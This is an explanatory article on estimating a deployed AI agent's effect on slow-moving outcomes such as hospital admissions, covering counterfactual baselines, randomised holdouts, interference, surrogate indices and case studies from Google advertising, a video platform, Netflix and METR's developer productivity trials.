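# Counterfactual baselines for estimating an AI agent's impact on slow-moving outcomes

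## What a counterfactual baseline is and why slow outcomes need one

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of the outcome that would have occurred if an AI agent had not acted. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as booking appointments, setting prices or deciding which customers get a discount, without a person approving each one. Its operator measures the agent's impact by subtracting the baseline from the observed outcome. The observed outcome is recorded, but the baseline has to be estimated because nobody has records of what would have happened without the agent.

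For a fast outcome, this is fairly easy. A website can show its old page to a random half of its visitors and compare clicks by the end of the afternoon. Slow-moving outcomes, such as hospital admissions and customer retention, show the effect of today's actions only after months or years, and by then much else has changed.

### The clinic example

In an invented example, a regional health service runs an agent that schedules nurse calls and home visits for patients with chronic illnesses, hoping to keep them out of hospital. When the agent starts, admissions stand at 20 per 100 patients a year. Without the agent, they would fall to 19 within two years because better drugs arrive. In the clinics the agent serves, they fall to 17 over the same period. The true impact on those clinics is therefore 19 − 17 = 2 admissions avoided per 100 patients a year.

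An analyst who only compares before and after gets 20 − 17 = 3, which credits the agent with the drop from 20 to 19 that would have happened anyway. The baseline is off by about 5% (20 instead of 19), but the estimated impact is off by 50% (3 instead of 2). A small error in the baseline causes a large error in the impact whenever the effect is small relative to the level of the outcome, as it usually is for outcomes like hospital admissions.

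With real patients, a before-and-after comparison has suggested a large effect where a randomised trial found none. *Health Care Hotspotting* reports a trial of a programme in Camden, New Jersey, that sent nurses and social workers to patients with repeated hospital admissions. The trial randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the usual-care group. The adjusted difference was 0.82 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.97 to 7.61, so a modest benefit or a modest harm remains possible. Yet a comparison of the programme patients' own admissions in the six months before and after enrolment suggested a drop of 38 percentage points. Admissions in the usual-care group fell similarly. The programme enrolled people after a period of unusually frequent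 admissions, and admissions tend to fall after such periods. A scheduling agent that picks patients by their recent admissions would show a similar drop even if its calls had no effect.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write this with potential outcomes, a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives each unit, such as a patient or a clinic, two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). For the treated clinics, Y(1) is 17 admissions and Y(0) is 19, so the effect is −2, or 2 admissions avoided.

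A clinic either has the agent in a given year or does not, so only one of its two potential outcomes ever happens. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) uses Paul Holland's term for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Better record-keeping does not solve it. In the paper's example, five of ten people get a new treatment. Even if those ten are the whole population of interest and every result is recorded, each person's outcome under the other condition is missing, which is ten of the twenty potential outcomes.

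One might object that the health service did see its clinics without the agent, two years earlier. The textbook deals with this objection through a headache. Someone has a headache, takes an aspirin, and the headache goes away. It is tempting to think that this person has now revealed both outcomes, but the person before the pill and the person after it are two different units, with four potential outcomes between them. The clinics work the same way:

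| | Without the agent, Y(0) | With the agent, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20, on record | never seen |
| Two years later | 19, never seen | 17, on record |

The agent's impact is the difference along the bottom row. The before-and-after method compares figures on the diagonal instead, so it gives the right answer only if the 19 equals the 20, meaning nothing would have changed without the agent. The textbook calls that assumption strong and "fundamentally untestable". It is a strong assumption even for a headache over one hour, and a much stronger one for hospital admissions over two years.

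So the analyst needs other units whose outcomes can stand in for the missing outcome. Sometimes no such units exist. Athey and Imbens mention the question of how a particular firm would have done without its merger, which no randomised experiment can answer. When there are other units, how well their outcomes serve as a substitute depends heavily on how some units came to get the treatment and others did not.

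### The effect on the treated and the full-deployment effect

The 2 admissions avoided are the effect on the treated, which is the average difference between Y(0) and Y(1) over the units the agent serves. An operator considering extending the agent to every clinic needs the full-deployment effect instead. This is the average outcome if the agent served everyone minus the average if it served no one. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) calls it the global average treatment effect and says it is often what an experimenter wants to estimate.

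The two can easily differ. Suppose the agent serves half of the region's patients, having started with the clinics whose patients had the most to gain, and its calls would avoid only 1 admission per 100 patients in the remaining clinics. The effect on the treated is still 2 admissions avoided per 100 patients, but the full-deployment effect is the average of 2 and 1, or 1.5.

A third measure, the total effect, is useful when the agent itself decides whom to treat. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect of a treatment rule as the average of Y(T) − Y(0) over the whole population, where T is 1 for the people the rule selects and 0 for everyone else, so people who aren't selected contribute zero. In the example, the total effect is 1 admission avoided per 100 patients in the region, because half of the patients avoid 2 admissions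 per 100 and the other half get no benefit. An agent that called only the one patient with the most to gain would have a large effect on the treated but a total effect close to zero.

The effect on the treated and the full-deployment effect can have opposite signs. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients with a health score and a treatment that lowers the score by about 0.5 on average but raises it for some. A doctor with perfect foresight treats only the patients whom the treatment will not hurt, and her treated patients score 2.17 higher than her untreated ones. A doctor who flips a coin finds a difference of −0.55, close to the average effect for the whole group. The first doctor does help the people she treats, but the simulation's distributions imply an average benefit of only about 0.64. Most of the 2.17 difference arises because the patients she picked would have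 scored higher than the others even without treatment. Any agent that is good at choosing whom to call resembles the first doctor, so a plain comparison of its patients with everyone else will mislead in the same way.

The best field evidence on how far early results carry over comes from a programme by the company Opower, which mailed households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Opower ran 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million American households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the effect in the next 101, and overestimated the savings by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. The press had credited the programme with savings of around 2%. The early trials measured the early sites well, but those sites differed from the later ones. Utilities in environmentalist areas had signed up sooner,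 and their customers responded more. Utilities had also started with heavy users, who had more to cut. An operator who launches an agent where it seems most promising is making a similar selection. This is sensible, but the effect on the first clinics will probably overstate the effect on the rest.

### The no-interference assumption

Writing only Y(1) and Y(0) for a clinic assumes that its admissions depend on whether the agent serves that clinic, but not on which other clinics it serves. This no-interference assumption is one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which Donald Rubin named.

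With ten clinics, there are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, ways to assign the agent, and in principle each clinic could have a different number of admissions under every one. Assuming no interference reduces each clinic's 1,024 possible outcomes to two, one with the agent and one without it. The assumption also makes the full-deployment effect the average of the effects on single units, which is why the calculation of 1.5 above was so short.

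Many treatments violate this assumption. Vaccines are the standard example, since a person's risk of infection depends on who else in the community is vaccinated, as *Causal Inference* (2025) explains. Athey and Imbens give the example of job training, which may make it harder for unemployed people who don't receive it to find work. In the clinic example, if the agent books nurses for its own patients and leaves neighbouring clinics short, admissions at those clinics rise, and they no longer show what would have happened without the agent.

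When units affect one another, the full-deployment effect is the difference between the whole system with a change in place everywhere and the whole system with the change nowhere. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) defines it for an online marketplace as the difference in booking rates between these two conditions, each measured after the market has settled. A trial on a small share of users shows neither condition. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) makes this point about recommendation systems, where a small trial measures the new system in an environment that the old one still largely shapes.

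The other half of SUTVA is the assumption that there is only one version of the treatment. In a study of smoking and lung cancer, the type of cigarette may matter, in which case "smoking" is not a single treatment. For software that changes every few months, this assumption is at least as troublesome as the first.

### What slowness adds

All of this applies to headaches as much as to hospital admissions. The wait makes the missing 19 harder to estimate, for several reasons.

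The simplest reason is that outside conditions change. Over two years the clinics will go through two flu seasons, staff will turn over, and a hospital may change its rules on whom it admits. Any of these can shift admissions by more than the agent's impact of 2. These shifts can also make the agent's impact look too small. If admissions would have risen to 22 without the agent, the before-and-after figure of 3 would have understated a true impact of 5.

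A long randomised experiment would account for outside trends, because they affect both groups equally. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes experiments that run until effects stabilise as the conceptual gold standard, and cites online advertising experiments in which users took several months to settle into their new behaviour. Other outcomes take far longer. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) gives the examples of job training's effect on later earnings and small classes' effect on high school graduation, which require following participants for years. *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (2026) says that cost, dropout and ethics typically rule out experiments on that scale. For example, nurses who believe that the calls work would be reluctant to withhold them from frail patients for two years.

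Dropout can bias the baseline as well as shrink the sample, because the people who leave are rarely a random selection. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients in the comparison clinics are so frail that they average one admission a year each, and that the other 90 have 9 admissions between them, for a total of 19. If half of the frail patients quit the study because they want the nurse calls, the comparison clinics are left with 14 admissions among 95 patients, or 14.7 per 100. The treated clinics' 17 per 100 is lower than the original 19 but higher than 14.7, so the treatment would appear to do harm.

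METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran into this problem in a study of programmers. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. An earlier round, in the first half of 2025, had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the later round, which began that August and collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers, many people no longer wanted to work without the tools. Some declined to take part (a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed), and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. For the returning developers, the estimate was now 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but regards its data as only very weak evidence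 of how large. Although time per task is a quick outcome, the comparison deteriorated in less than a year, and the clinics have to wait two years for their outcome.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) observes that many long-term experiments test a treatment that keeps changing while they run. If the health service installs a new version of its agent every six months, the 2 admissions avoided are the combined result of four successive versions. A useless first version and an excellent fourth could produce the same 17 as an excellent first and a useless fourth, so the operator can't tell from that figure whether the version now running, the one they have to decide about, is any good.

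Finally, many actions contribute to a single late result. Over two years, one patient might get fifty calls and six visits. If she stays out of hospital, a "no agent at all" baseline measures the combined effect of the calls and visits. Judging whether the Friday calls are worth the nurses' time requires a different baseline, in which the agent does everything except call on Fridays. The effects estimated this way need not add up to 2, since a call may matter only because a visit the month before turned up a mistake in the patient's medication. A closely related problem is how to isolate the long-term effect of one refinement among many, which *Evaluating for the long term* treats as still open.

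### Four places to get a baseline

Four methods can supply the missing 19, and they differ mainly in where they get it.

- A randomised holdout group is a set of clinics, chosen by chance, that the agent never serves, and their admissions are the baseline.
- Difference-in-differences uses the change in other clinics: if admissions fell by 1 where there was no agent, the analyst takes 1 off the treated clinics' starting level of 20.
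- Synthetic control uses a weighted mix of untreated clinics, with the weights set so that the mix tracks the treated clinic's admissions in the years before the agent arrived.
- Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions, made under some other rule, to estimate what would have followed from a rule that schedules no calls.

None of them gets rid of the wait by itself, so analysts often try to predict the late outcome from an early measurement, called a surrogate. For the clinics, the surrogate might be the share of patients still taking their medication after three months.

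## Randomised holdout groups over months and years

A health service that draws lots to decide which patients the agent serves can expect two similar groups. Frail patients, patients with helpful families and patients about to start a better drug will be split roughly equally between the groups, as will patients with traits that nobody recorded. The holdout group's admissions after two years can therefore stand in for the missing 19.

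### Running a holdout

1. Choose the unit of randomisation, which could be a patient, a clinic or, in studies of work tools, a single task. Small units are plentiful, which makes the estimate precise. But if the agent books nurses whom the holdout patients also need, the service may have to randomise whole clinics, and that takes many more patients for the same precision.
2. Assign each unit with a random number generator before the agent acts, save the list, and check that the two groups had similar admissions in the previous year.
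3. Keep the agent away from the holdout. Blocking its calls is the easy part. Nurses must also not copy its methods for patients outside its group.
4. Count admissions the same way in both groups, from hospital records rather than the agent's own notes, which cover only the patients it calls.
5. Subtract the agent group's average from the holdout's average.

The last step is the whole estimator:

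estimated impact = (average admissions in the holdout) − (average admissions in the agent's group)

standard error = √(s²ₕ / nₕ + s²ₐ / nₐ)

Here s² is the variance of admissions between patients in a group, n is the number of patients in it, and h and a stand for the holdout and the agent's group. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose the service wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, if the agent really avoids 2 admissions per 100 patients a year. The standard error then has to be no larger than 2 divided by 2.8, or about 0.71 per 100. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) If admissions strike patients independently and at random, the variance of a patient's yearly count equals its average, so it is 0.19 in the holdout and 0.17 in the agent's group.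 With groups of equal size:

n = 2.8² × (0.19 + 0.17) / 0.02² ≈ 7,060 patients per group

A trial with 1,000 patients per group would have a standard error of 1.9 per 100. Even if its estimate were exactly right, the interval would run from 1.7 extra admissions to 5.7 avoided. Real trials need more than 7,060 patients per group, because admissions are concentrated among frail patients. If 10 in every 100 patients average one admission a year and the other 90 average 0.1, the requirement rises to about 9,600 per group. Detecting an effect half the size would take about four times as many patients.

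Equal groups keep the total number of patients low but leave half of them without the agent. With a 10% holdout, the service needs about 41,000 patients in total instead of 14,100, but only 4,100 of them go without the agent. The holdout needs at least 3,700 patients however many the agent serves, because its average has to be precise enough.

### What the holdout goes without

A holdout can go without one feature, without a year's changes, or without the agent altogether, and each version estimates something different.

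To measure what the Friday calls add to the rest of the agent's work, the service can withhold them from a random tenth of patients and compare that group's outcomes with everyone else's. The difference may be close to zero even if the Friday calls would help on their own, because the Monday calls catch most of the same problems.

To measure the effect of a year's development, the service can keep a random group on the January version until December while everyone else gets each change as it is released. The difference in outcomes between the groups in December is the combined effect of the year's changes. Suppose ten new features each seemed to avoid 0.2 admissions per 100 patients, for a total of 2, but the January group has only 1 more admission per 100 patients than everyone else. Then the features' effects overlap or chance inflated some of the ten estimates. The January version may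 also get worse with age. If its list of drugs goes out of date, the difference includes that too and overstates the benefit of the year's changes.

When the holdout gets no agent and developers keep updating the agent for everyone else, the gap between the groups measures the combined effect of every version, in the order patients received them. That is the right number for deciding whether the programme has been worth its cost so far. To decide about the current version, the service has to randomise again. When version 4 arrives, it can keep a random half of the agent's patients on version 3, which measures the gain from the update for people who have already had the earlier versions. Or it can move a random half of the holdout onto version 4, which measures that version's effect on people who have never had the agent. Either option takes another two years, and with an update every six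 months the agent will be on version 8 by then.

### Google's advertising experiments

Months of exposure to a treatment can change how people respond to it. Google's search advertising team studied this problem. Showing more ads may raise revenue immediately, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads in general, which the team called ads blindness. The team wanted to measure the long-term effect. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines this as the final impact after full launch, once users have changed their behaviour in response.

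Showing new ads to a random set of users for months and comparing their clicks with everyone else's is not enough to isolate the effect of what users learn. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that the difference in clicks combines this learned effect with the immediate effect of a different page. The learned effect is often much smaller, so seasonal changes in the immediate effect can hide it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang tried to correct for these changes with statistical models and found it "basically impossible".

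After the treatment period, the researchers showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from the preceding months of different exposure.

The team could not measure the effect this way until the treatment had ended, so they added another experiment that ran alongside it. Every day they drew a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally saw the old ads, and showed them the new ads for that day only. Each day, both groups saw the same new ads, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them. The difference between the groups was the learned effect, which the team could track as it grew. Across ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves.

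These studies usually took about three months each. The units were cookies, the small files that identify a browser. One objection was that the results might reflect some peculiarity of cookies that survive that long. Hohnhold and colleagues answered that ad quality reliably predicted the learned effect, and that there was no reason for it to predict a flaw in the cookies. This is a fair answer, but users annoyed by bad ads might also clear their cookies sooner.

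In response to these results, Google changed its ad-ranking function in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reported that both users and the business benefited.

A scheduling agent could use the same design to find out whether patients tire of its calls. Each day it would call a few randomly chosen patients from the holdout and compare their answer rate with that of patients who have been getting calls for a year. This only works for outcomes that respond on the same day, such as answering the phone. For hospital admissions, which take longer to respond, the service would have to use the slower method of treating both groups alike at the end.

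### Following an effect after the treatment stops

Some effects outlast the treatment by weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which wanted people to go to bed earlier. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for eight days, the platform made a random 10% of its users more likely to see a clip of a celebrity telling them to go to sleep. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip. The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group, for the campaign week and the eight weeks after it.

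Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign week. The paper's week-by-week figures show an increase of 13.82% in that week and 3.60% eight weeks later. Total use was up by 2.18% at first and by roughly 1% for six more weeks, and then the difference disappeared. Luo and colleagues think the platform's recommendation system learned from how people responded to the clips and kept showing them related videos. If the system also used some of what it learned to choose videos for the comparison users, the estimates are too low.

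The standard errors for the campaign week treat each user's eight days as independent observations, although the platform randomised users, not days. A user's days resemble each other, so the true standard errors are larger, by a factor of up to 2.8 (the square root of eight). The late-night effect is large enough to remain well clear of zero even after the largest correction. The same mistake would matter far more in a clinic trial whose effect is barely three standard errors from zero.

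Only 18.48% of the boosted users received a clip, as did 2.26% of the comparison group, so the 14.75% is the effect of being in the boosted group (the intention-to-treat effect). To get the effect on the people the boost reached, the researchers divided 14.75% by the difference in exposure, 16.22 percentage points, which gives an increase of around 90% in late-night use. The division assumes that assignment changed nothing for users whose exposure stayed the same. Some evidence supports this assumption, since the two groups showed no significant difference among users who never opened the app at night.

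Comparing users who saw a clip with users who did not would be a mistake, because people who are awake at 3 a.m. are more likely to see one and would have used the app more at night anyway. A health service would make the same mistake if it compared patients who answered the phone with those who did not. It should compare patients by the group they were assigned to, although this makes the effect harder to detect. If 80% of the agent's patients answer and nurses call 10% of the holdout anyway, an effect of 2 admissions per 100 patients reached shrinks to 1.4 per 100 patients assigned, and the service needs about twice as many patients to detect it.

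### METR's developer trials

Unlike users of a video app, programmers who have to work without AI know that they are in a holdout, and METR's two trials show how much that knowledge can matter.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The study covered 16 developers and 246 tasks.

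METR's second trial had 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new recruits, working on tasks from 143 code repositories. The new recruits' tasks took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The returning developers' tasks took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval that also included zero. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR still takes the data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. The estimates alone can't support that judgement, so it also has to be based on what METR knows about the missing tasks and on conversations with participants.

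Between 30% and 50% of surveyed developers told METR that they were holding back tasks, but nobody knows what share of tasks they held back. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Developers who hold back tasks and developers who decline to join both probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%, but if the developer holds back the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of only 5%. METR says the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but in this example holding back a minority of tasks hides most of the saving.

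The first trial had some of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR thinks the main reason for the refusals was developers' higher expectations of AI, rather than the pay cut. Both changes happened at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects.

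Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Abandoning a task after assignment makes the two groups less comparable, whereas never submitting it only changes which tasks the result applies to. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks assigned to be done without AI, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it was.

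METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the speedup. That is reasonable as far as the refusals are concerned, but other errors could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who started an agent and then turned to other work found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions.

METR listed six ways forward, three of which keep a randomised comparison. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people comply. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding back the ones they dread, though the tasks would be less like their usual work. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, but METR expects that more people would then refuse to join and the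 estimate would be less precise. The other three proposals are to collect data on how developers use AI in practice, give them questionnaires, and test what agents can do by themselves.

### What METR has measured since

METR's *Notes*, which lists the organisation's smaller pieces of research, includes no new randomised trial of developers up to mid-November 2026. Its other estimates use baselines from sources other than such trials.

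METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and relied on them to imagine their work without AI. The median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and 3 times as fast. People are bad at making such estimates. In the first trial, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points.

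METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate the baseline. From 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent, the model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without one. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, but METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison. The person with the largest savings often ran several agents at once, which suggests that a trial with one task at a time may miss part of the benefit.

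People also take on tasks with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* therefore distinguishes the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the gain in value. A developer who builds an unnecessary dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains very little value despite the huge speedup. A trial that randomises tasks measures the time saved on whatever tasks people submit, so it can't show how much more valuable their work has become.

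Other estimates use the past as the baseline. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from a report by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he infers that coding agents at least doubled each researcher's output, but others at METR disagree. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

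This is a before-and-after comparison of growth rates, so it depends on the earlier period being typical. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration would have happened anyway. A holdout group would show how much, but no AI company is likely to keep half of its researchers away from AI for a year.

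### Dropout, cost and ethics

A clinic trial has an advantage over METR's because it can still measure outcomes for patients who drop out. A hospital admission appears in the records even if the patient has left the programme, whereas an unfinished task has no completion time. The service should keep counting each patient in the group she was randomly assigned to, whether or not she still takes the calls.

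Without those records, losing even a few patients can leave it unclear whether the agent helped or did harm. In the earlier example, the comparison group of 100 lost five frail patients and was left with 14 admissions. If the missing five had between zero and two admissions each, the group's true total is between 14 and 24. The agent's group had 17, so the agent's effect could be anywhere from 3 extra admissions to 7 avoided. Adding more patients would not narrow that range, because it comes from the missing outcomes and not from chance.

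The larger the holdout, the more harm comes from withholding the agent. If the agent prevents 2 admissions per 100 patients a year, a holdout of 7,060 patients will have about 141 admissions a year that the agent would have prevented, and a holdout of 4,100 will have 82.

The main argument for withholding the agent is that nobody knows yet whether it works. The Camden programme also looked excellent until its trial compared it with usual care. Without a holdout, nurses may spend years making calls that prevent nothing when they could be doing other work. The argument weakens as evidence comes in, so the service should decide before launch when it will look at the results and how strong a benefit would end the trial. If it checks every month and stops at the first significant difference, it will often stop on a difference that arose by chance.

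When there are too few nurses to serve everyone at first, choosing patients by lottery doesn't reduce the number the service can help. This reason for a holdout disappears as capacity grows, possibly before two years are up. The service could instead choose a new holdout every year, so that no patient goes without the agent for long. But then no comparison patient has gone two years without the agent, and those who had it the year before may still benefit from its earlier calls, which would make its impact look smaller.

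Holdouts also get harder to maintain as agents improve. METR expects that randomised trials of AI tools may become more expensive, because the extra effort of working without AI keeps growing. A health service has its best chance of keeping a two-year holdout if it randomises at launch, while patients and nurses still doubt that the calls help.

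## Predicting late outcomes from early signals

The health service has to decide whether to keep paying for the agent long before a two-year holdout produces results. In the meantime, it can use a surrogate, such as the share of patients still taking their medication after three months, to predict the agent's effect on admissions.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have long used early measurements to predict late outcomes. In AIDS trials, for example, they can measure the amount of virus in the blood well before they can compare death rates. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines many early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. It requires historical records of both early measurements and late outcomes, and a short randomised experiment that records only the early measurements.

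1. In the historical records, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and from what was known about each patient beforehand.
2. Run the experiment until the same early measurements are available for both groups.
3. Use the model to predict a late outcome for every patient in both groups.
4. Subtract the agent group's average prediction from the comparison group's.

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) write the index as E[Y | S, X], the expected late outcome Y in the historical data given the early signals S and prior characteristics X.

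Suppose old records show that patients who are still taking their medication after three months go on to have 15 admissions per 100 a year, and that the others have 25. In the experiment, 60% of the comparison patients and 80% of the agent's patients are still taking it. The predictions are then:

comparison group: 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19

agent's group: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 = 17

The estimated impact is 2 admissions avoided per 100 patients a year, and the service has it 21 months early.

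The estimate also has a much smaller standard error than a direct count of admissions. With 1,000 patients per group, its standard error is 0.2 per 100 if the 15 and the 25 are exact, compared with 1.9 for counting a year's admissions. The index is more precise because it ignores variation in admissions unrelated to medication. But its confidence interval covers only statistical noise, as *Evaluating for the long term* warns, not the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong.

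### What has to be true

Random assignment makes the two groups in the experiment comparable. The step from signal to outcome needs further assumptions.

The index relies on the assumption that the agent affects the late outcome only through the early signals. If nurses on home visits also fix loose carpets, patients will have fewer falls and fewer admissions, but the index won't reflect this benefit because the patients' medication habits haven't changed. Adding early measurements, such as falls in the first three months, makes the assumption more plausible.

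The index is reliable only if nothing unobserved affects both the signal and the outcome. Patients with well-organised households are more likely to take their medication, and they may also eat better and see a doctor sooner. Suppose that in the old records, patients who take their medication have 10 fewer admissions per 100 patients than those who don't, but the medication accounts for only 4 of the 10. Getting another 20 patients in 100 to take it then avoids 0.8 admissions, while the index shows 2. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so an index based on viewing overstates the effect on subscriptions of getting people to watch more.

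Statisticians often combine these two assumptions into one condition, called surrogacy, which requires that knowing who had the agent does not help predict the outcome once the signals and prior characteristics are known. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that a hidden common cause breaks this condition even if the agent's whole effect passes through the signal. Patients in the comparison group who take their medication manage it by themselves, while some in the agent's group take it only because of the calls. Patients who take their medication in the agent's group are therefore less organised on average than those with the same signal in the comparison group, so they will have more admissions than the index predicts.

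The relation between signal and outcome also has to be the same in the experiment as in the historical records. A better drug could lower the 15 to 12. A change in measurement could have a similar effect, for instance if the historical records counted prescriptions collected and the experiment uses patients' own reports.

If all of this holds, the average late outcome under condition a (with or without the agent) is E[E[μ(S, X) | A = a, X]] (*The Proximal Surrogate Index*, 2026). Here μ is the index and A is the condition a patient was assigned to. The analyst averages the predictions for patients in that condition with the same characteristics X, then averages over the characteristics. The formula uses no late outcomes from the experiment, so the service cannot check the answer until those outcomes arrive.

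### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a signal that is correlated with good outcomes and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved the drug because patients with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

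The same thing can happen in the clinics even if the medication never hurts anyone. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients are sturdy and have 10 admissions per 100 patients a year whether or not they take their medication. The other 20 are frail and have 40 admissions per 100 patients a year with the medication and 70 without it. The agent's calls persuade many sturdy patients to take their medication but confuse some of the frail ones, who stop taking it.

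| Per 100 patients | Sturdy patients taking medication | Frail patients taking medication | All taking medication | Admissions predicted by the index | Actual admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 50 | 10 | 60 | 19 | 19 |
| With the agent | 75 | 5 | 80 | 17 | 20.5 |

The old records again show 15 admissions per 100 among patients who take their medication and 25 among the rest, so the index predicts that the agent will prevent 2 admissions. In fact, the agent causes 1.5 extra admissions. If the service had recorded which patients were frail and fitted the model separately for each group, it would have correctly predicted 20.5 admissions per 100.

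The biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for spotting this danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reproduces. Might the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the signal? Might a common cause explain why the signal and the outcome are correlated? Might the treatment change the signal in people in whom the signal doesn't affect the outcome? In the table, the answer to the last question is yes.

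Organisations that run many experiments can also deal with hidden common causes by comparing past experiments whose late outcomes are known. Each experiment shows how much a change moved the signal and how much it moved the outcome. Randomisation balances free time and other hidden causes between groups on average, so the comparison shows how moving the signal affects the outcome. However, most experiments have very small effects, so chance differences between groups can bring the bias back. For example, a group that happens to contain more keen users will score high on both signal and outcome. Bibaut and colleagues remove this bias by splitting each experiment's users at random and taking the signal from one part and the outcome from another.

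This approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are signals in the index, and a health service with one new agent has none. It also assumes, roughly, that a change in the signal has the same effect whoever it happens to. That assumption is false in the table, so even a hundred past experiments might not have prevented the mistake.

### How often early and late effects disagree

*Evaluating for the long term* (Sigerson et al., 2026) reports the results of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that published cases make reversals look more common than they are, because reversals make better stories. Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

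Participants also thought the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the same metric, was often hard to improve on. For example, a platform would take a change's effect on visits in the first week, perhaps multiply it by a conversion factor, and use the result to predict the effect on visits after six months.

In the largest published check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test arms. They predicted users' average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same metric. The prediction and the full 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

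That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant. Calling every effect insignificant would therefore have been right 79% of the time. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, which guarantees some agreement. Zhang and colleagues report that 86.5% of the index's results were not significant. With shares of 79% and 86.5%, agreement can be at most 92.5%, so at least one of the three figures must be slightly off.

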